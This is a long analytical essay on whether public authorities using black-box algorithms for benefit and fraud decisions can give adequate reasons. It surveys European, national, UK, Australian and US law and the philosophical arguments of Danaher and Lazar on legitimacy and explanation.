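Amnesty calls the model a black box, but it uses the term for any system whose inputs and workings are hidden from its users or from other people. By that definition, even the claimant's two-fact equation would be a black box if the authority kept the weights from its staff. The officials' ignorance therefore doesn't prove that the model was too complex for experts to understand. If the officials' screens had only lacked a breakdown of the score, a better display would have solved the problem.

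An explanation would not have solved the families' larger problem. Someone who knew why the model had selected her would still have had to repay a large sum because of a missing signature. The tax authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to recover money whether or not the accusations were correct. Amnesty presents the model as a small part of the scandal. In both countries the authorities took money they had no right to take, so neither case shows whether a decision can be fully justified while its real causes stay unknown. An invented case is more useful for answering that question.

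### Reasons written after the decision

After checking the claimant's file, the authority uses a black-box system to determine whether she was overpaid. The system correctly returns "overpaid". A language model then receives the file and the answer and drafts a letter. The letter cites the right regulation, the date her working hours went up, and the payslips that prove it. A tribunal would find no fault in it. But none of these grounds affected the system's answer, which depended on her postcode and how a caseworker punctuated his notes.

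The letter would give a false account of what the system did, but it is a sound justification of the finding. It is harder to say whether the authority has met its duty to give reasons.

In *What's in the Box?* (2019), Olsen, Slosser and two colleagues at the University of Copenhagen make the best-developed case for answering yes. They argue that administrative law requires a legal explanation of a decision and has never required a causal one. Their example is a Danish parent who applies for compensation for lost earnings while caring for a sick child. The municipality refuses because the illness is not "serious, chronic or long-term", as the statute requires. An adequate explanation would give the parent the legal grounds, the important facts and the links between them, including any judgement the official had to exercise.

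Nobody expects the municipality to describe what the caseworker's neurons did, or to supply a biography of everyone who handled the file. Such a description could be correct and still be useless to the parent, because it would not connect the refusal to the statute. Olsen and colleagues think the mathematics inside an algorithm is irrelevant for the same reason. If an opaque system drafts a decision and the legal reasons are good, the opacity alone cannot make the decision invalid. They compare the official to a professional translator whose finished work nobody values less because the software that produced the first draft is secret.

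The comparison with neurons is persuasive against a demand for the model's weights, but it leaves out the considerations that the official actually took into account, which are distinct from both his brain cells and the text of the statute. If he refused the parent because of her nationality and then wrote a letter about the illness, she could reasonably object without knowing any neuroscience. Similarly, auditors can test whether the postcode affected a black-box system's answer by changing the postcode, without reading the model's weights.

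The wording of the law also causes some trouble for the argument. Olsen and colleagues themselves say that Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful and to set out the grounds that "led to" the decision, but the regulation and the payslips did not lead to the black box's answer.

Their best response is that the black box did not make the decision, because in the arrangement they defend, software only drafts and an official decides. If an official reads the claimant's letter, checks the payslips against the regulation, and would have refused to sign had they not matched, then those grounds led to the decision, even if software drafted them. But the grounds play no part in the decision if the official signs without reading.

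The purposes of the duty to give reasons support the same conclusion. Olsen and colleagues list three: reasons show that a decision is lawful, make the authority test the facts against the law, and make an appeal easier. A letter that no official has read can serve the first and third purposes, because the claimant and a tribunal can check it, but it does not make the authority test its own case. A sensible condition, then, is that the letter meets the duty in full only if someone would have dropped the finding had its grounds failed.

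Olsen and colleagues anticipate the worry that officials will sign whatever the machine produces. They reply that this matters only if the machine's drafts are legally worse than those officials would have written. That may be right about the accuracy of a batch of decisions, but the authority won't be able to notice when the drafts get worse unless somebody is still comparing them with something.

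### The administrative Turing test

Their proposal for making that comparison borrows from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the "administrative Turing test", an authority sends a share of its cases, say 10 percent, to both a caseworker and an algorithm. Each drafts a decision with reasons. A second official receives both drafts in a standard format, without knowing which is the algorithm's, and bases the final decision on whichever is more convincing and better explains the outcome to the citizen. The algorithm then learns from the final decision. The authority may use machine drafting only if officials cannot readily tell the algorithm's drafts from the caseworkers'.

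The paper also suggests splitting the remaining work, so that the algorithm drafts perhaps 80 percent of cases and people draft the rest from scratch. Without new human decisions, the system would learn from its own output or keep following the practice of the years in which it was trained.

The test is most informative when the drafts disagree. An authority might run it on 1,000 cases and find that the reviewing official rejects the algorithm's outcome in 60 of them. If 50 of those 60 concern foreign nationals, the authority has found a pattern that no single letter would have revealed. Hiding which draft the algorithm wrote helps, because the reviewer cannot simply defer to the algorithm.

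When both drafts reach the same result, the authority learns much less from the test. The claimant's letter would pass easily because it is correct and well written, and the reviewer, who sees only the text, would not learn about the postcode. Language models write convincing prose well, and a procedure that rewards the more convincing draft may favour them for that reason alone. The test can show that a machine's reasons are as good as a caseworker's, but it was not designed to show that they are the machine's real reasons. Olsen and colleagues would say the law does not require this.

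### Whether good reasons can hide the real ones

In a chapter of Vinge and Fjaestad's collection *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), the philosopher Karim Jebari imagines a judge who convicts a defendant on a coin toss. The verdict would be unacceptable even if the defendant had committed the crime, because a proper decision must be made for the right kind of reasons. Few people would think the judge could repair the trial by writing an excellent judgment afterwards. They would object mainly that an innocent defendant would have faced the same risk of conviction.

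The danger is greater when a system selects which cases to open. Suppose it sends only foreign nationals' files for recalculation, and everyone who then receives a letter really was overpaid. Each letter is accurate and each debt, taken alone, is lawful, but citizens with identical overpayments keep the money because nobody looks at their files. The selection is discriminatory, yet a statement of reasons for the debt need not mention why the authority examined the file. Even the blind comparison of drafts would not reveal the discrimination if the authority ran it only on files the system had selected.

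Olsen and colleagues reply that human officials can hide their real reasons too, and that the law already deals with this through appeals and judicial review. They add that someone challenging a decision may find more to examine in an algorithm than in a caseworker, whose prejudices leave no comparable record. Following the legal scholar Marion Oswald, they mention the relevance of the input data, the factors the designers left out, and the system's past performance.

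This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody having access to the record. The paper maintains elsewhere that recipients cannot demand insight into the underlying computations. It also supports algorithmic transparency as a general aim, and the two positions are compatible if auditors or courts can get the information when claimants cannot. But then the statement of reasons cannot protect against hidden reasons without supervision of the system.

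They could also argue that knowing the real causes would seldom win the claimant her case. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) supports them. It distinguishes four levels at which someone might contest a decision and concludes that explanations of a model reach only the lowest two. Explanations can reveal local inaccuracies, or show that the system goes wrong on some file close to hers, but they cannot show that it misjudged what her own file warranted, let alone what was actually true of her. To show that, she needs other evidence, such as disagreement about her case among equally good models.

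But a claimant may want a review even if it would not overturn the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn a decision. The postcode is only enough to start a review. It would not cancel a debt that the payslips prove, but it would give her grounds to ask for an investigation of the system, which might help people whose payslips do not prove a debt.

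*Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by three of the four Copenhagen authors, restates their standard as "the human standard of reason giving, no more, no less" and concedes a further weakness in it. Refusal letters often consist of boilerplate and a vague remark that the applicant did not meet the criteria, and holding machines to the present standard could entrench that habit. It would also make real reasons easier to hide, because a vague letter is consistent with almost any reason for refusal. A letter that has to address the claimant's own dates and payslips at least gives her something to check.

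## What the law requires of authorities that use algorithms

A claimant who wants more than a vague letter needs a legal rule that entitles her to it. Depending on the rule, an authority that uses an algorithm may have to disclose material such as source code, explain how an output came about, state reasons for its decision, or put a person in charge of the decision. A rule that requires one of these often doesn't require the others. It also matters whether the authority owes the duty to the claimant, to a judge or to the public.

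### The European rule on fully automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds both companies and public authorities. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. European regulators treat this right as a prohibition, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*, so a human must be involved in such decisions even if nobody invokes the right.

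The GDPR makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that EU or national law authorises. Authorities mostly need the last. For contracts and consent, the GDPR guarantees at least that the person can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect her. A benefit claimant's protection against full automation therefore depends heavily on her own country's legislation.

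It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when an algorithm flags a claim, because people carry out the investigation that follows. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a ministry that scores claims might be making the decision even though a council officer writes the letter.

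The ruling made Dutch ministers worry that their tax office's profiling might be unlawful. The government's lawyer thought it likely that automated risk selection could fall under Article 22. The finance ministry then asked the data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about tools that select tax returns and benefit claims, and the regulator's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) records the request. Much should depend on the consequences of being selected. The families whose childcare payments stopped after the model selected them would have a far stronger case than someone who only has to send in a payslip.

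### The explanation a person can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage with no binding force of its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

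A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. A court-appointed expert thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals that produced those values. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the agency's explanation.

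The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula would not be enough by itself, nor would a detailed description of every step, and the system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

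The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation. A letter that cites sound legal grounds for an overpayment when the system had relied on a postcode might satisfy the Copenhagen scholars' standard for administrative reasons, but it could not satisfy this one. LIME and similar methods are also in doubt, because the weights of a stand-in model are not the principles that the authority applied. A counterfactual explanation fits the Court's suggestion much better, but the authority can still choose which of several true counterfactuals to report, a problem the Court did not address.

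The Court's reason for the right was that people cannot effectively contest a decision they don't understand. That makes its insistence on brevity slightly awkward, because a short account may suit CK, but an adviser helping her with a challenge would probably prefer the formula. The judgment does not forbid giving CK both.

Companies that claim trade secrecy must give the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the claimant may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

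### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The guaranteed right to this explanation covers decisions within Article 22, so it depends on whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators' 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, so an official who approves every score without thinking about it does not take the decision outside Article 22.

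The Dutch regulator has tried to define meaningful human intervention in terms an organisation can check, beginning with a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the draft, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The final guidance, issued in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all the relevant factors and not just the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The officials in the childcare benefits scandal, who saw a high score but no reason for it, would have struggled to meet these standards for case review.

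In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions, for the way it had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Software cut drivers off for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint and cooperated in the case. Its statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention", so the case does not show how much human intervention would have been enough.

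Uber is appealing the fine. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Even if the fine is upheld, authorities learn from it only that a process with no human involvement is unlawful. It would not settle the harder case of an official who spends twenty seconds on each flag and agrees with nearly all of them.

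Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The national governments' compromise text of April 2026 instead kept a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the Council of the European Union's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments settled their negotiating position on the wider package in October. Talks with the European Parliament come next.

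### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases its rules on the risk a system poses and places duties on both its developer and the organisation that uses it. Its high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges developers to build high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, a public body using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike the GDPR, the Act requires human control even when an official makes the final decision, and it covers supervision of the system as well as review of individual cases. McClune (2026) complains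 in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody says how to carry out this oversight or who should do it. She is writing about companies, but a benefits office would face similar uncertainty.

Article 86 gives an affected person a right to an explanation from the authority. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, and the second part comes close to a statement of reasons. The right applies to significant decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so an official's participation does not remove it. But it requires a less detailed explanation than the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An authority could arguably comply by writing that a model scored the claim as high risk and that an official then found undeclared income in the payslips, without revealing what raised the score.

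The Act also does not cover some of the simplest systems, because its definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people. It would probably not have covered Robodebt.

Claimants do not have most of these protections yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list. Systems already in use by that date come under the Act only if their designs change significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits model now in service could therefore run for over three more years before these duties apply to it.

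It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It lies outside the chapter that the amendment postponed, which suggests that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Anyone who invoked Article 86 today would therefore first have to show that it already applies.

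### France, Italy and Spain

A 1978 French law barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Forty years later, a new law allowed authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, and the Constitutional Council upheld it in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018.

It did so because of the conditions attached. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm, and it may not use sensitive data. If she brings an administrative appeal, the authority cannot decide it by algorithm alone. It must also control the system well enough to explain to her, in detail and intelligibly, how the system processed her case. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The same applies to an algorithm whose workings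 the authority cannot disclose because of legal secrecy.

The ban covers algorithms that revise their own rules, although people sometimes describe it as a ban on all machine learning. A random forest that its designers trained once, tested and then froze does not do this. An authority using one would instead have difficulty with the duty to explain, since a path through several hundred trees is hard to describe both in detail and intelligibly. The ban fits the self-learning Dutch childcare model better.

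A separate provision of the French administrative code, Article L. 311-3-1, also covers decisions that an algorithm only helped to make. On request, the authority must tell the person how much and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it processed, and which parameters it applied to their situation, with their weights. This is almost exactly the information an adviser would want for checking the calculation. The law makes an exception for material whose release would hamper the detection of offences, and an authority would very likely claim that exception for a fraud score.

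In Italy, judges developed the rules first. Teachers went to court after the education ministry's software assigned them to posts far from home, with little regard for their preferences. In judgment 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that authorities may automate such work. But it required that citizens and judges be able to know the algorithm fully, and that the authority explain the technical formula in terms of the legal rule behind it. In judgment 8472, later that year, the court added that a human must be able to check, confirm or reject the result and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also refused to accept the software suppliers' confidentiality as a reason to keep the algorithm secret.

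The Italian standard requires authorities to translate a formula into a legal rule. This is reasonable for a hand-coded system, which is based on someone's reading of the law, but a neural network trained on old files may contain no such rule. A strict reading of the standard would then bar authorities from using the network for decisions where the law requires a rule, however well they described its behaviour.

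Parliament has since gone further on human involvement with Article 14 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025. Authorities may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for the outcome. The people concerned must be able to know how the AI works and trace its use. However, the article sets no standard for how closely the responsible person must look at an individual case.

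Spain's leading case is about whether the government must disclose the source code of BOSCO, a hand-coded program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was turning away people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the code. The authorities refused, and lower courts upheld the refusal. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to grant access, rejecting the claims that intellectual property and security justified keeping the code secret.

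The judgment is compatible with the European ruling that a formula is not an explanation, because the two help people with different needs. CK needed to understand one result, while Civio wanted to compare a program with the statute it was supposed to apply, and the code is the best possible evidence for that comparison. Disclosing the code would be less useful for a black-box system, because a neural network's code shows how the designers built and trained it, but what it learned is stored in millions of weights.

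### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, authorities have been allowed to make significant decisions entirely by automated means, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the authority must tell the affected person about such a decision, let her respond to it and challenge it, and have a human step in if she asks. Human review therefore now comes after the decision instead of before it, somewhat like an appeal, and depends on the claimant asking for it.

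None of these safeguards applies where a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) looks for a remedy in older law. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a minister had ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for its grammar schools in time, as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers. A decision-maker has to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

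Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should extend to the system itself. An official would need some basis for believing that the system was suitable and reliable, and the more heavily she relied on it, the more she would need to know. With the housing-benefit model, for example, councils found wrong payments only about half as often as the pilot had. On Huq's approach, a council that kept relying on the pilot figure when it used the scores might have failed to inquire.

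The case would still be hard to win. The authority decides how far to inquire, and judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strong enough for AI and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once officials rely on it heavily. That seems right for a system nobody has tested. The standard offers less protection against a system that performs acceptably on average but badly for a particular group, since officials could cite the average as a reasonable basis for relying on it. The duty also concerns what the official knows, and does not by itself entitle the claimant to an explanation.

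Australia has no counterpart to Article 22. Its social security legislation lets a computer program make decisions and treats them as the department head's own, so claimants keep their ordinary rights of review. Under general administrative law, people can also often demand a written statement of an authority's findings of fact, the evidence for them and its reasons.

The fiction matters because Australian courts have looked for human reasoning behind a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him off interest on his debt. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that no decision had been made, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The absence of a human decision therefore worked against the taxpayer, who could not rely on the letter.

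From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations and federal agencies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decision computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. The duty applies even when an official is involved in the decision, but the disclosure need only be general, so a claimant would learn that the agency uses such programs but not what one of them did with her file. The Robodebt Royal Commission had wanted much more, including algorithms open to independent examination.

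### Loomis and the American approach

The best-known American case is that of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial system that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Its maker treated the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not challenge the score without seeing how it was calculated.

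In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, who had challenged the use of an algorithmic score in his sentencing. The court reasoned that he could check the answers about himself used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports containing a score to include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that studies have raised questions about whether the system rates minority offenders too harshly. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must state other factors that independently support the sentence.

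The court therefore required reasons from the judge and some disclosure about the system's limits, but no explanation of the score. This assumes that the judge can set the score aside when considering the other factors. If the score has already made a long sentence seem natural, the judge may easily find other factors to support it, and the written reasons will not show the score's influence.

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), the law professor Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American law requires only limited transparency from agencies that use algorithms. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", in which government explains why it acts. They argue that neither requires an agency to show how a black-box system arrived at each output. The agency need only explain the system's purpose,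 design and basic functioning. It might state what it told the system to predict, what kind of data it used and how it tested the results. Judges already defer to agencies on difficult technical questions, so they would be unlikely to ask for more.

This works well for some uses. If a tax agency uses a model to choose returns for audit, the taxpayer usually has no right to be told why the agency chose hers, and the audit will produce its own evidence. A public account of what the model predicts and how often it is right would improve on what many agencies offer now.

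A description of the system works less well for a decision to stop someone's benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must receive notice of the reasons, and a hearing, before the state cuts off their payments. The description would be identical in every letter. A claimant could learn from it that the model predicts overpayments and is right nine times in ten, but she would still not know which fact to dispute, or whether the model was wrong about her.

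Coglianese and Lehr can answer that due process is flexible. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost of extra procedure, and an agency can let people correct their own data. That helps the claimant if the fault lies in her data. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers objected instead to a private company's secret formula, which the district used to rate them. It could dismiss those with low scores. A federal judge refused to throw out their due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check that the scores were right. The case settled, so it set no firm rule, but it suggests that a general account may not be enough when someone's job depends on a single number.

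An agency could meet the objection without explaining how the model works. Once the flag has led to an investigation, the agency could base its decision on payslips and dates, and state those in the letter. That would give the claimant something to answer, provided the decision really was based on that evidence. The basic-functioning standard would then apply to choosing whom to investigate, and the ordinary duty to give reasons would apply to the decision that follows.

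### What changes when an official signs

The law can treat claimants very differently depending on whether an authority lets software refuse a benefit or has an official approve the refusal, even if the model is the same.

| Rule | What it demands, and from whom | If an official makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human, from the authority, unless an exception applies | Does not apply if the involvement is meaningful |
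| GDPR, Article 15 | A faithful explanation, from the authority | No longer guaranteed if the involvement is meaningful |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role, from the authority | Still applies |
| French code, Article L. 311-3-1 | An explanation with data and weights, from the authority | Still applies |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information, a hearing and human intervention, from the authority | Does not apply if the involvement is meaningful |
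| *State v. Loomis* | Independent reasons, from the judge | Applies because a judge decides |

It makes sense for some rules to stop applying when an official is involved, because they exist to protect people from decisions that nobody has considered. An official who has considered the case can give reasons and answer for them. But her involvement doesn't make the score any easier to understand. If the score shaped her view of the file, the claimant has as much interest in knowing what went into it as if no official had been involved.

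The rules also give authorities a reason to add an official's signature to automated decisions. Hiring someone to approve refusals may cost less than building a system that can explain them, and it may remove the duty to explain. The requirement that human involvement be meaningful is supposed to prevent this. But *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) points out that the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for other information matters most where an official works alongside a partly automated process. These safeguards are also most likely to lapse in that arrangement.

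A claimant who suspects that the official merely signed the system's decision has to prove it. She would need to know how long the official spent on her file, what the screen showed and how often that official overrules the system, and the authority holds all of this information. In April 2026 the Dutch regulator published a survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reports. Even those who do know may receive a letter that carries an official's name and does not mention a score, so they have no reason to ask for human intervention.

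## Arguments that legitimacy depends on explanation

A letter that leaves out the score may be lawful, but a law can permit an authority to do things it has no right to do. Several philosophers argue that an authority loses some or all of its right to decide when it cannot explain the systems it uses to make decisions. They disagree about what it has to explain and to whom, so a system that meets one philosopher's standard may fail another's.

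### Participation and comprehension

The most sweeping argument is Danaher's. He uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can contribute to them. He means the word neutrally. The trouble comes from what such systems do to people's understanding:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
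2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's participation and comprehension.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Amazon's warehouses show how people can come to rely on a system they can't follow. A traditional storekeeper shelves books with books and lamps with lamps, so anyone who knows the scheme can find a lamp. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, so unrelated goods sit side by side and workers need the software to direct them. The workers know the arrangement is meant to be efficient, and may well agree with that aim, but they can't follow the arrangement itself. Danaher fears that government could become equally hard to follow if it starts with systems that are easy to understand and builds on them until nobody understands the result.

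Danaher argues that if an authority is going to coerce people and still respect them as moral equals, it has to let them scrutinise the factors that make its system work. Citizens therefore need to know more than the warehouse workers do. A tax authority, for example, can't just announce that its software picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. Danaher doesn't ask for every technical detail, but he notes that "interpretable" in machine learning often means interpretable to trained colleagues, which he considers insufficient for political purposes.

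If Danaher is right, even a glass-box system may not be enough for legitimacy. The claimant's two-fact equation would meet his standard if the authority explained it in plain words, but the regression with 5,000 variables probably wouldn't, even though experts can inspect it. Danaher also doubts that authorities will choose readable systems, because companies and agencies have an interest in secrecy and making a model interpretable seems to involve trade-offs. Designers also tend to build new algorithms on top of older ones, so even a readable model can be part of a process that nobody could describe as a whole.

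Critics mostly dispute the argument's first premise. Read strictly, it implies that nearly every modern state is illegitimate. Few citizens could explain how the state calculates their pension, and most have little reason to find out, since learning takes time and one vote rarely changes anything. A more believable premise is that incomprehension reduces a decision's legitimacy without destroying it. An authority could then compensate with better results. Citizens who never understood the old procedure, and whose officials could not always explain their decisions, would perhaps lose little when a machine took over.

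The weaker premise is more plausible, but it still leaves the authority with something to make up for, and publishing a formula may not be enough. Anyone who has studied statistics can understand a published logistic regression, but the people it scores for housing benefit have low incomes and are among those least able to pay for a course or an adviser. Most of the citizens best able to follow the model will never be scored by it. If comprehension matters at all, the authority should help to pay for it. Danaher admits that citizens already defer to experts on many things, but he calls this a compromise that people should probably overcome if they can, and worries that data-mining will widen the gap between citizens and experts.

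Danaher does not conclude that authorities should dismantle their systems. Resistance would be difficult, because the technology that collects the data is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. It would also sacrifice benefits. Understaffed revenue agencies could catch tax evasion they now miss, and the recovered money would pay for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky adds that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He suspects that some privileged people dislike automated profiling because they cannot count on it to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since designers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design could reduce the problem. People who resist an opaque system therefore have to weigh the loss of comprehension against better and possibly fairer results.

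He also sees no easy way to keep the systems and restore participation. Even where experts can interpret a model well enough to review it, citizens and courts have to take the experts' word, so the experts end up ruling instead. He considers giving each citizen an AI assistant to make sense of official systems, but citizens would then depend on whoever built the assistant. In chess teams made up of a person and a computer, he notes, top-ranked players can be a handicap because they second-guess the machine. Citizens might likewise do best by deferring to their assistants, and would then understand the systems no better than before.

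The chess comparison somewhat understates the assistant's usefulness. A chess team wants to win, whereas the claimant wants to know why she received a letter, and an assistant that walked her through a published equation would tell her. It could not do so if the authority kept the equation secret or had no equation that anyone could read.

### The publicity requirement

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, begins with power, which he defines as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. He asks three things about anyone who governs: what they use power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. Good aims answer only the question of what. The argument concerns the other two:

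1. An authority may govern people in high-stakes matters only if it follows proper procedures and has democratic authorisation, unless some extremely valuable goal leaves no other way.
2. It meets those standards only if reasonably competent citizens can find out that it does.
3. Citizens can find out only if the authority is able to explain how it decides.
4. So an authority that governs with algorithms must be able to explain its decisions or its decision-making systems.

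The argument depends mostly on the publicity requirement, the condition about what citizens can find out. Lazar defends it with a story about a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. She was chosen, but she cannot show it. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give her authority, because authority consists partly in people being able to know about it.

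One could object that the constable has authority and merely lacks proof of it, just as someone who loses the deeds to her house still owns it. But authority is supposed to give people a reason to obey, and an order from someone who might be any stranger gives them little reason. Lazar also has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the constables. Part of proper procedure is that citizens can hold officials to the rules and eventually replace them, and they can't do this if they have no way to find out that officials broke the rules.

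He thinks authorities owe explanations primarily to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. Suppose the claimant really was overpaid and there was good reason to investigate her. She may have little to complain about, even if nobody had authorised the scoring system. Her fellow citizens would still have grounds for complaint, because the authority acts in their name. So an authority need not enclose an explanation with every letter, as long as it can produce one on request.

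This gives Lazar an answer to officials who fear that fraudsters will learn to game the system. The authority can explain a sensitive system to elected representatives in private, as he thinks an army should explain its use of AI against an enemy. But a closed hearing would do little for the claimant, who might learn nothing from it about her own case.

Citizens want an explanation that lets them check the authority's conduct, and it need not describe how an inscrutable model works internally. Most of the relevant facts lie outside the model: which rule the system is supposed to apply, what data its designers trained it on, who authorised it, and who answers for its mistakes. An auditor can find others by testing the system. The auditor can change one detail in a file to see whether similar people receive similar treatment, or alter the file very slightly to see whether the result changes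 sharply. With the housing-benefit model, the auditor could change only a claimant's gender and compare the scores. They may well differ, since gender is one of the eleven facts the model uses, and ministers would then have to defend the difference.

Lazar does have some reservations about black boxes. He also wants explanations to show that a system responds to features that are relevant to the decision, and he asks designers, where possible, to build models that show how much each feature contributed. He compares a community governed by models that even scientists cannot understand to a person who makes every decision by horoscope. Both may do well, but neither is fully in charge of its own life. This objection could apply even to a black box that passes every outside test. If the argument is sound, facts about the system must be public, and the authority has a reason, though not a strict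 duty, to prefer a glass box.

Many people would say that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that the same reasoning would excuse a wise and benevolent dictator. He adds that medicine has features that government often lacks. Trials can establish whether a treatment works, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want the same thing they do. A claimant and the office investigating her want different things. Lazar accepts that the medical case gives some guidance about when people can tolerate opacity, so opacity would be easier to justify in a well-tested system run by a trustworthy body.

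Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that Lazar's standards are too easy to meet. After the United Kingdom cancelled school-leaving exams during the pandemic, the government used a hand-coded algorithm to predict grades from each school's past results and the ranking of its pupils. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. On Pamuk's reading, the algorithm still met Lazar's standards because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on legally protected grounds.

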